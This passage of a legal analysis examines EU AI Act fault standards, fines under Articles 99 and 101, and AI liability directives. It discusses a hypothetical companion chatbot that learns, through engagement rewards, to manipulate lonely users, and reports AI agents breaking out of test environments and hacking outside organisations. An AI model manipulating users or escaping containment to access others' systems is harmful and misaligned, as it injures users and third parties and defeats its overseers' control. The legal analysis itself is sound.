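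The Court of Justice could still disagree with the Commission. A ban on only deliberate manipulation would miss manipulation that a system learns by itself, which is one of the main ways AI differs from older sales tricks. But under the Commission's reading, the word "purposefully" adds very little. The court could give that word more weight without making "or the effect" redundant, because that phrase also applies to subliminal and deceptive techniques. The Commission's own guidelines also call for a narrow interpretation of the bans, since breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

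### A companion chatbot that learns to exploit loneliness

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot by rewarding it for every minute that users spend talking to it. Nobody tells it to manipulate them, but it learns to keep lonely users talking longer by pleading with them not to leave and suggesting that their friends do not care about them. Some users stop seeing their friends, and a few become seriously depressed.

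Under the 2021 draft, a regulator would probably have lost a case against the company. The company wanted longer conversations, and it would have denied acting "in order to" distort anyone's behaviour. The regulator could have replied that keeping people online against their better judgement is a distortion. But the draft's ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of age or disability. The chatbot's pleas are not subliminal, because users can read them, and loneliness does not count as age or disability. Even without the purpose requirement, the ban would not have covered this chatbot unless it also included manipulative techniques that people can see.

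Point (b) of the final text would not help much either. The European Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from it because anyone can be lonely, though point (b) could apply if the users were children. Exploiting loneliness may instead fall under point (a), whose conditions the chatbot probably meets. It learned to plead because pleading earned a reward, so the manipulation is hardly incidental, and users turn down invitations they would otherwise have accepted. The guidelines also give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but they exclude an app whose humanlike personality keeps users engaged without making serious harm or unhealthy dependency likely.

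Causation would be the hardest condition to prove. Lonely people may become depressed anyway, so the company would blame their circumstances. A regulator could compare the newer version's users with similar users of an earlier version that did not plead. If the newer version's users did much worse, loneliness alone would be a poor explanation. The company would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had rewarded only time spent.

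Whether the managers acted with dolus eventualis or recklessness depends on what they knew. The table assumes that the depression counts as an injury under the relevant criminal offence.

| Test | Nobody at the company noticed | Managers saw the risk but trusted a new filter | Managers saw the risk and accepted the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | Probably not banned | Probably not banned | Probably not banned |
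| Final AI Act | Probably banned | Probably banned, unless the filter was an adequate safeguard | Probably banned |
| Dolus eventualis | No | No: conscious negligence | Yes |
| Recklessness (Model Penal Code) | No | Yes, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | Yes, on the same condition |

The final Act differs most from the criminal standards when nobody at the company noticed the manipulation. A company that never studied how its chatbot kept people talking would avoid both dolus eventualis and recklessness, but could still break the ban. Because the ban covers unintended effects, companies have a reason to look for manipulation before a regulator does. If managers trusted a filter to prevent manipulation, a German court would consider whether their trust was serious, while a regulator applying the Act would mainly consider whether the filter was good enough.

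### The bans added in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left points (a) and (b) unchanged but added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

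The new bans treat providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks them if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards, such as training it to refuse requests or filtering its output. The second test again resembles negligence, because it depends on what a provider could foresee and should have done. These safeguards are in the binding text, whereas those under point (a) come from the guidelines.

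A deployer breaks the new bans only by using a system "for the purpose of" generating the material. This is a much stricter requirement than recklessness or dolus eventualis. An advertising agency would apparently not break the ban if it kept using an image generator for ordinary advertisements, knowing that the generator occasionally undresses the people in its pictures and accepting that this would happen again. If the same agency used a manipulative chatbot, it could break point (a) without any harmful purpose.

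The negotiators deliberately chose narrow wording. In an April note, the Council of the EU (2026) reported agreement that the new bans should not cover harmless systems. The European Union also justified the limits by citing freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Image generators have many lawful uses, so a ban based only on their possible effects could affect many ordinary users.

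The amendments also changed who enforces Article 5. If the companion company had built its chatbot on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national regulator, would generally investigate the company and decide on any fine.

### Whether the ban catches blameless companies

A company might test its chatbot for months, find nothing wrong and respond quickly to complaints. If the chatbot then began behaving in a harmful way that no expert had seen before, the company could breach the same ban as a business that manipulated people deliberately. The Turin judges kept dolus eventualis narrow because intent carries heavy penalties, and a fine of up to 7% of turnover raises a similar concern. Grady (2022) opposed even the narrower 2021 draft, arguing in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* that other legal safeguards made the ban unnecessary and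 that it would harm legitimate uses of AI. Texas, by contrast, later required intent.

Supporters of the effect test can reply that an effect alone is never enough. A regulator must also establish a forbidden technique, an impaired decision, significant harm and the causal links between them. If the company could not have foreseen the harm and had taken sensible precautions, it has a good argument under the guidelines that the ban does not apply. An order to withdraw a chatbot need not imply that anyone behaved badly, just as the recall of a faulty product need not. Blame matters more when a regulator sets a fine, and the Act's separate rules on fines require the regulator to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

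The reply is weaker if the harm has already happened. Point (a) covers a system that "causes *or* is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm, and only the second alternative mentions likelihood. On a literal reading, a company whose chatbot has actually harmed people could break the ban even if nobody could have predicted the harm. The company would then have to rely on the recital and the guidelines, neither of which binds a court as the article does.

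Few such companies are likely to meet all the conditions of the ban, though. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold high but finds parts of it highly subjective. A careful company may therefore be unlikely to break the ban but still struggle to tell in advance whether a persuasive product is lawful.

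## When the EU AI Act's fines depend on fault

A company can break the AI Act's ban on manipulation without meaning to, but that doesn't settle whether a regulator can fine it without proving fault. The Act's two main rules on fines treat fault differently. Article 99 covers most breaches, and the national authorities that usually apply it weigh intent or negligence as one circumstance among several. Article 101 covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only the European Commission can fine a company under Article 101, and only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

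### The wording of the two rules

Most breaches that Article 99 covers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *Bußgelder der KI-VO* (2024), a chart by the law firm Taylor Wessing. This is less than half the maximum for banned practices. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, and Germany did so in July 2026 with its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

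The Act also lists circumstances for authorities to consider. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, another law firm's copy of the text, includes "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement", whether the company reported the breach itself, and what it did to limit the harm. It also includes the company's technical and organisational precautions, so an authority has to consider how careful the company was even apart from the item that names negligence.

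Under Article 101, which the European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider "intentionally or negligently" did one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
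- failed to take a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk
- refused the Commission access to a model that it wanted to evaluate

Before fining a company, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Suppose engineers warn that an AI agent might escape from a closed test environment. The managers run the test anyway, and the agent gets out and damages another company's computers. A German criminal court would have to decide whether the managers accepted that outcome or trusted that the barriers would hold. Under Article 101, either attitude is enough for a fine, provided that the company breached a duty under the Act. The company could also be fined if the managers carelessly left the warning unread.

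The line between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence therefore affects at most the amount of the fine. That effect is clearer under Article 99, which expressly lists whether the breach was intentional or negligent as a factor in setting the amount. Article 101 makes fault a condition for a fine but leaves it out of the criteria for the amount, which are mainly the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission could treat a deliberate breach as graver, but the Act does not specify how much graver.

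### From cartels to tenants' files

The phrase "intentionally or negligently" comes from competition law. Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003 uses it to describe when the Commission can fine companies for forming cartels or abusing a dominant position. Article 83 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lists the intentional or negligent character of a breach among the factors that authorities consider. It does not expressly rule out fining a company that was not at fault.

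The Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the point on 5 December 2023 in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin*, a case about a property group with about 163,000 homes. In 2017 Berlin's data protection authority found that the group was keeping tenants' identity, tax and health insurance records in an archive. The authority could not establish whether the group still needed the records or would ever delete them, and asked it to erase them by the end of the year. Deutsche Wohnen replied that this was technically and legally impossible, and later started moving to a new system. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional breach.

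A Berlin court dismissed the case because, as it read German law, the authority first had to attribute the breach to one of the company's managers or representatives. The German government doubted this reading, because German law also allowed "anonymous" fines when a business had failed to supervise its staff. The appeal judges answered that such a failure was often impossible to prove, and asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

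The Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company without identifying a guilty individual. A company is responsible for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, and requiring this identification under national law would make fines less of a deterrent. But the authority must establish that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Court rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU that member states could dispense with fault, partly because none of the factors in Article 83 refers to liability without wrongdoing.

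The court then explained that little fault is needed. An authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not the company knew that it was breaking the rules. Its management need not have taken part in the infringement or known about it. Deutsche Wohnen would find it hard to plead ignorance under this test, since the authority had told it in 2017 what was wrong with its archive.

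Unlike continental intent, the test has no volitional element. It also differs from recklessness, because it concerns the company's awareness that its conduct was unlawful rather than its awareness that someone might be harmed. The Court applied the test to intent and negligence together, so it did not have to draw a line between them. The phrase "could not be unaware" does suggest that the breach must have been fairly plain, which could help a company when the law is unclear.

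Competition cases limit that help. The Court took the test from judgments including *Schenker* (2013), in which it held that freight companies could be fined for agreeing prices even though lawyers had advised them that their arrangement was lawful.

In the companion case, C-683/21, the CJEU considered a fine against Lithuania's National Public Health Centre. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* gives the amount as €12,000 and states that an organisation can also be liable for what a contractor does with data on its behalf. A similar rule under the AI Act would stop a company from avoiding fines by hiring a contractor to run its tests.

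The German law firm Heuking (2023) objected that the Court had not explained how to determine a company's intent or negligence apart from any individual's conduct. One way is Perrier's proposal to measure what the company could have learned from its own records. A company that had a cheap and reliable way to discover a breach but did not use it would struggle to show that it could have been unaware.

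### Whether Article 99 requires fault

*Deutsche Wohnen* interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what Article 99 of the AI Act requires. The table compares the three rules.

| | GDPR, Article 83 | AI Act, Article 99 | AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually decides on the fine | National data protection authorities | National authorities | European Commission |
| Highest limit | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €35 million or 7% | €15 million or 3% |
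| Where intent and negligence appear | Among the factors, and in a rule on multiple breaches | Among the factors | As a condition |
| Is fault required? | Yes, since *Deutsche Wohnen* | Unsettled | Yes |

The wording of Article 99 supports requiring fault, because it repeats the GDPR's phrase and lists no factor that refers to liability without wrongdoing. The higher limits on fines also support this reading. It would be strange if the Commission had to prove negligence before fining a large AI developer 3% of its turnover, while a national authority could fine a company 7% of its turnover when it had not been careless.

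There are also good arguments that Article 99 does not require fault. The Court stressed that Article 83 leaves member states no discretion over the conditions for a fine, whereas Article 99 instructs them to lay down rules on penalties. The Court also relied on the GDPR's rule about multiple breaches, which refers to companies that infringe "intentionally or negligently" and has no counterpart in Article 99. Article 101 shows that the legislators made fault an explicit condition when they wanted to.

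The argument from discretion is weakened because member states must write their rules within the terms of the Act. If some states punished blameless companies and others did not, competitors would face different risks for the same conduct. The Court gave that as a reason against no-fault fines under the GDPR. The Court would probably require fault under Article 99 too, though the Act's text supports this less firmly than the GDPR's does.

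Even if fault is only a factor, its absence could still prevent a fine. The EDPB (2023), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, explained that authorities use the GDPR's factors to decide both whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Ireland's regulator had proposed not to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and the board used the factors to conclude that a fine was necessary. Authorities must use Article 99's list for the same two decisions. For a company whose well-tested chatbot becomes manipulative in a way no expert foresaw, whether fault is a condition or a factor would matter mainly on appeal. If it is a condition, the company can have the fine annulled by showing that the authority did not prove fault, but if it is a factor, the company has to persuade the court that the authority gave too little weight to its lack of fault.

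The answer may also determine whether an authority has to find a responsible individual. If Article 99 leaves the conditions for fines to national law, a German court could require a link to a particular manager, as the Berlin court did.

### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's powers under Article 101 took effect on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

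Both handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific advisers for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

The Commission may open formal investigations next. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or wait until January. On 6 December, the Commission still said publicly that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act. OpenAI also faces litigation in California over the Hugging Face attack.

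Breaking into another organisation's computers is not itself a breach of the AI Act, so the Commission would have to identify a duty that the companies failed to meet. Providers of the most advanced models must address systemic risks, which include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An escape is evidence of a poor assessment but does not prove one, because it can happen even when a company has been careful. The Commission would need to know what the companies had tested beforehand, what warnings they had, and how well they had isolated the agents.

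If the Court reads Article 101 as it read the GDPR, the Commission would have to show that the company could not have been unaware that its precautions fell short of its duties. It would not have to prove that anyone wanted or accepted the attacks, or find the engineer who left a gap in the barriers. What the agents were trying to do would not matter either. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western AI companies, though not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But a company that signed a detailed description of its duties would also find it harder to claim that it did not know them.

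### The research exemption

The companies' main defence would be that the Act does not cover their conduct, so the question of fault would not arise. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", the Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent was put into service because it escaped.

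A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. This comparison explains why the public needs protection, but it is weaker evidence that the Act provides it, because putting a model on the market normally means supplying it to someone, and nobody supplies an agent that breaks out.

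The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits this exception poorly.

The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This has some support in one of the Act's recitals, according to which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, although purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights fall outside the rules. An agent that hacks outsiders is hard to describe as purely internal. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risks, similarly argues that the exemption must not create a "regulatory black hole".

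The Next Web reported that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, whereas MLex described the models as unreleased. If Sol was already on the European market, the exemption, which protects only work done before a model's release, would not cover tests of it, and much of this debate could be unnecessary for OpenAI.

If the Commission's reading prevails, the companies could still argue that they could not have known it in July. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". *Schenker* weakens the companies' argument, because companies normally bear the risk that their lawyers are wrong. But the freight companies in *Schenker* had fixed prices, which competition law plainly restricts, while the legislators who wrote the AI Act may never have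 considered an escaping agent. Doubt about the law would at least be a reason for a smaller fine. Companies will find it harder to rely on that doubt for later incidents, now that the Commission has made its position public.

Timing is a further difficulty because both incidents were public before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The providers' duties had already applied for a year, but the companies could object that a fine for their conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid the objection by proving a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment left uncorrected. It could also rely on newer events. In early September, MLex reported another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, this time against a German website.

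The companies' replies to the Commission could be easier grounds for a fine. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is punishable on its own. As with Britain's information offences for self-driving cars, officials would only have to examine a specific document. Negligence is enough here too. If a company left important logs out of its reply because nobody searched for them properly, the Commission could fine it without proving that anyone meant to hide them.

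## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the new Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate people harmed by AI systems. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives (EU laws that member states must write into their own law) to help such people sue. The AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants who alleged that someone was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other became the new Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

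### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

In most countries, a person who sues over someone's fault must prove an intentional or negligent act, damage, and a causal link between the two. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have kept these requirements but made fault and causation easier to prove.

Article 1 limited the proposal to non-contractual civil claims. It excluded criminal liability and left the definition of fault to national law. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), individuals, companies and other organisations could use the rules to sue anyone at fault, including a business that merely used an AI system, for any kind of damage that national law recognised.

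Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk AI systems, an AI Act category that includes many systems used in hiring and education. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed them would first ask its provider or user for the relevant records. If refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, if they had enough evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to take trade secrets into account. If a defendant disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could still try to disprove it.

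Article 4 dealt with causation, which is hard to prove when nobody can explain why a system produced a particular output. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the output if three conditions held:

- The defendant, or someone for whom it was responsible, had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this unless the court presumed it under Article 3.
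- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
- The claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, had led to the damage.

A company's failure to register its system with an authority would not meet the first condition in a claim for physical injury, because registration does not directly protect people from injury. The second condition might be met if a company carelessly let a machine leave its permitted area and the machine hurt someone outside it.

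In a claim against the provider of a high-risk system, only these breaches of the AI Act could trigger the presumption: poor training data, too little transparency, inadequate provision for human oversight, insufficient accuracy or security, and failure to correct or withdraw a faulty system. A business that used such a system could trigger it by ignoring the instructions or feeding the system irrelevant data.

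For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. This gave companies a reason to keep good records and hand them over. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. It did not normally apply to private individuals who simply switched a system on and used it as intended. When the presumption did apply, the defendant could still defeat it, for example by proving that the damage could not have resulted from its breach.

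### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a recruitment system automatically rejects a 57-year-old accountant. She learns that it rejected several other well-qualified applicants over 50 within minutes. The company that built the system refuses her request for its test results.

A judge finds her claim plausible and orders the provider to disclose its records on age bias, but not its source code. The records show that most of the training data described successful applicants under 40, and that nobody had checked it for bias. The provider has therefore breached the AI Act's requirements on training data, which are meant partly to prevent discrimination. The breach probably influenced the rejection. The court would presume the causal link, so the accountant would not have to explain how the data had led the system to reject her.

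She would still have to prove that the rejection caused her a loss. If 200 people had applied for the job, the provider could argue that she would probably not have got it anyway. National law would determine whether she could be compensated for losing the chance of a job.

The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the system rejected everyone without a particular licence, whatever their age, and that she did not have one. It would not be enough to say that the system weighs thousands of factors and nobody knows which one mattered, because the presumption was designed for that kind of uncertainty.

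Her claim would be harder to win if a human recruiter had made the final decision. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice, and a recruitment system may do no more than rank the candidates. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), argues that this exclusion considerably weakened the proposal because people often follow a system's recommendation without checking it properly. She thinks courts could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on *Schufa*, a Court of Justice ruling on automated profiling. They could then have held that a decision was not really human if the system's advice had largely shaped it.

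The accountant would have needed the AI Liability Directive less in a claim against the employer, because EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once the facts suggest discrimination.

### Why the definition of fault stayed national

The Commission did not have to choose between continental and common-law standards of fault, because negligence is usually enough in a civil claim. If the provider's managers had seen signs of age bias, their attitude to it would rarely matter, whether the accountant sued in Germany or in Ireland, a common-law country in the EU.

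German law considers separately whether conduct was unlawful and whether the person was to blame for it, while French law combines these questions in the single concept of *faute*. The Commission said it had avoided defining fault or damage because their meaning "varies considerably across the Member States". It hoped the new rules would then fit easily into each country's law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive leaned somewhat toward an objective standard of fault. Its presumption of causation applied only if the defendant had breached a duty, and for providers of high-risk systems, the AI Act listed those duties. A court would have compared the provider's conduct with that list, regardless of what its managers had foreseen. France and Britain made a similar choice for automated cars, basing liability largely on the duties attached to a person's role.

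The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have harmonised only part of the law. Frattone objects on Verfassungsblog that the proposal left open what counts as fault, who owes a duty of care and how foreseeable an AI accident must be. Applicants with identical evidence might still have won in one country and lost in another.

### The withdrawal

Sources date the withdrawal differently because it happened in stages. The Commission announced its plan on 11 February 2025, approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, uses the October date.

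The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal, that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", had some basis. A group of countries led by France doubted the directive was necessary and thought it too complex, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability*. Poland, however, wanted to continue work on it while chairing the Council in the first half of 2025.

The European Parliament was also divided. In May 2025 its Internal Market Committee recommended rejecting the directive as premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal, wanted to keep it. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had given in to technology companies that feared liability for the harm their systems cause. The industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the decision to drop the proposal, while civil society organisations opposed the decision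 in an open letter.

Disagreement only partly explains the withdrawal, because the Commission gave up before Parliament had taken a position. Voss had planned a draft report for June 2025 and expected the full Parliament to vote in February 2026. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law to make the economy more competitive. Its announcement came just after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that Tiemo Wölken, a Socialist member of the European Parliament (MEP), sued the Commission for documents that might show whether American pressure played a part. Frattone thinks that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

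Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal: member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". They would have, because fault meant different things in different countries and governments could keep rules more favourable to claimants. But the withdrawal leaves larger differences, because there is now no common presumption. In 2022 the Commission had estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. It had also warned that countries would otherwise write their own rules, as Italy has since done with a national presumption of causation.

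Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to do so on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

### Defect in place of fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The definition of a product now expressly includes software. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points out that, under a recital, the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

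A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the instructions, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, it does not matter whether the managers accepted that risk or trusted that nobody would get hurt. A known failure rate does not automatically make the robot defective. The court would have to decide how reliably such a robot should recognise a crouching person, which may involve some of the same technical evidence as a negligence claim.

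The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, whether or not the product is a high-risk AI system. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm in question.
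- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances, and this caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. In technically complex cases, the claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, even after disclosure. The court must then presume whatever is too difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

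The worker might not need expert evidence about the robot's neural network. If the robot struck someone who was crouching in plain view, the worker's lawyers could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer could answer that the worker had entered a fenced area despite a warning. If the robot was defective but the worker had also been careless, the court could reduce the compensation or refuse it.

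The new rules also cover software that changes after the sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose only after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The robot's maker could therefore be liable if an update made the robot worse at recognising people, or if the maker could have fixed a dangerous error remotely but did not.

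A manufacturer still has a defence if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Its own ignorance is not enough, so it gains nothing by avoiding tests that would have revealed the defect. Member states can keep existing rules that exclude this defence, and can introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

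The new directive covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", but the old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither covered products marketed on that day. The EU corrected the wording in May 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the uncorrected date. A robot put on the market in 2025 stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2027.

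Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, but national judges must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### Who the new directive leaves out

The Product Liability Directive was meant to work alongside the withdrawn proposal, so it is narrower in several ways.

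| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, as national law defines it | Defect |
| Who can claim | Individuals, companies and other organisations | Individuals |
| Who may have to pay | Anyone at fault, including a business that used the system | Mainly manufacturers, and importers of products from outside the EU |
| Damage | Whatever national law recognises | Death, injury, and damage to property or data |
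| What the court may presume | Breach of a duty; a causal link between the fault and the output | Defect; a causal link between the defect and the damage |
| Stricter national rules | Allowed | Mostly forbidden |

Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A person who develops depression because of a defective companion chatbot could therefore claim, but a person who only loses friends could not. The directive does not cover damage to property or data used exclusively for work.

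The rejected accountant would have no claim under the new directive, because she has suffered discrimination and lost income but no injury. Frattone notes on Verfassungsblog that the directive excludes purely financial loss and violations of personality rights, which protect interests such as dignity and privacy. She would have to rely on national law and existing equality rules. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by the IAPP, pointed out that victims of discrimination still have such remedies, and thought that differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much. But unless national law gives her access to the provider's records, she may never learn why the system rejected her.

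The directive would not help a company like Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim. Even an individual harmed by an escaped AI agent might lose, since a developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. The withdrawn proposal would have let companies claim and did not expressly limit claims to systems already on the market. But Hugging Face would have had to prove that the developer was at fault.

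### Whether AI developers should be liable without fault

In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament called for a broader solution, with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for operators of other systems. In the Commission's later consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate, though many small firms were open to easing the burden of proof.

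The Commission's 2022 proposal postponed the decision on whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and carry insurance. It would have required the Commission to review the question five years after the deadline for member states to implement the directive. The Commission chose to wait because, it said, the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available. That was a fair reason for caution in 2022, but it has become weaker as companies have released more autonomous systems.

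Academics revived the idea in a study that the European Parliament's research service published in September 2024 and presented to the Legal Affairs Committee in January 2025. The study discussed combining strict and fault-based liability. It also recommended extending the proposed directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and turning it into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

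An invented example shows what strict liability changes. A company's AI system causes 100 worth of harm a year, and a precaution costing 40 would reduce the harm to 30.

- **Fault-based liability:** without the precaution, the company is negligent and pays 100. With it, the company spends 40 and the victims bear the remaining 30.
- **Strict liability:** without the precaution, the company pays 100. With it, the company spends 40 on the precaution and pays 30 in compensation, a total of 70.

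If courts establish the facts perfectly, the company has good reason to take the precaution under either rule. But if victims can prove fault in only one case out of three, a careless company expects to pay about 33, which is less than the cost of the precaution. Strict liability avoids this problem because victims don't have to prove fault. They still have to prove that the system caused their loss, so they might need disclosure and a presumption of causation.

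Businesses can object that a careful company pays 30 although it did nothing wrong. It could insure itself and raise its prices, but higher costs might keep a useful product off the market. This matters most when the product benefits people who do not pay for it, such as pedestrians who are safer because of automated cars. But someone has to bear the 30, and under fault-based liability it falls on the people who were hurt. Unlike them, the company can usually spread the cost over many customers.

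The objection is stronger for businesses and individuals who only use AI. Frattone argues that strict liability could be disproportionate if it covered all users of high-risk systems, including those without expertise. A small clinic that buys diagnostic software cannot inspect the training data or redesign the system. The developer can, so the case for making it liable without fault is better.

The incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents brought liability back to the European Parliament, where Socialist and Green MEPs called for new rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The Product Liability Directive already treats an AI product that injures a consumer much as it treats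 an exploding charger. Van Sparrentak also wants the rules to cover the development and testing of AI, which would be a much larger change.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, opposed new rules on the grounds that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, had said in an earlier interview that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victims. Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on the Commission's behalf. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward".

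## Italy's crime of omitting AI safety measures

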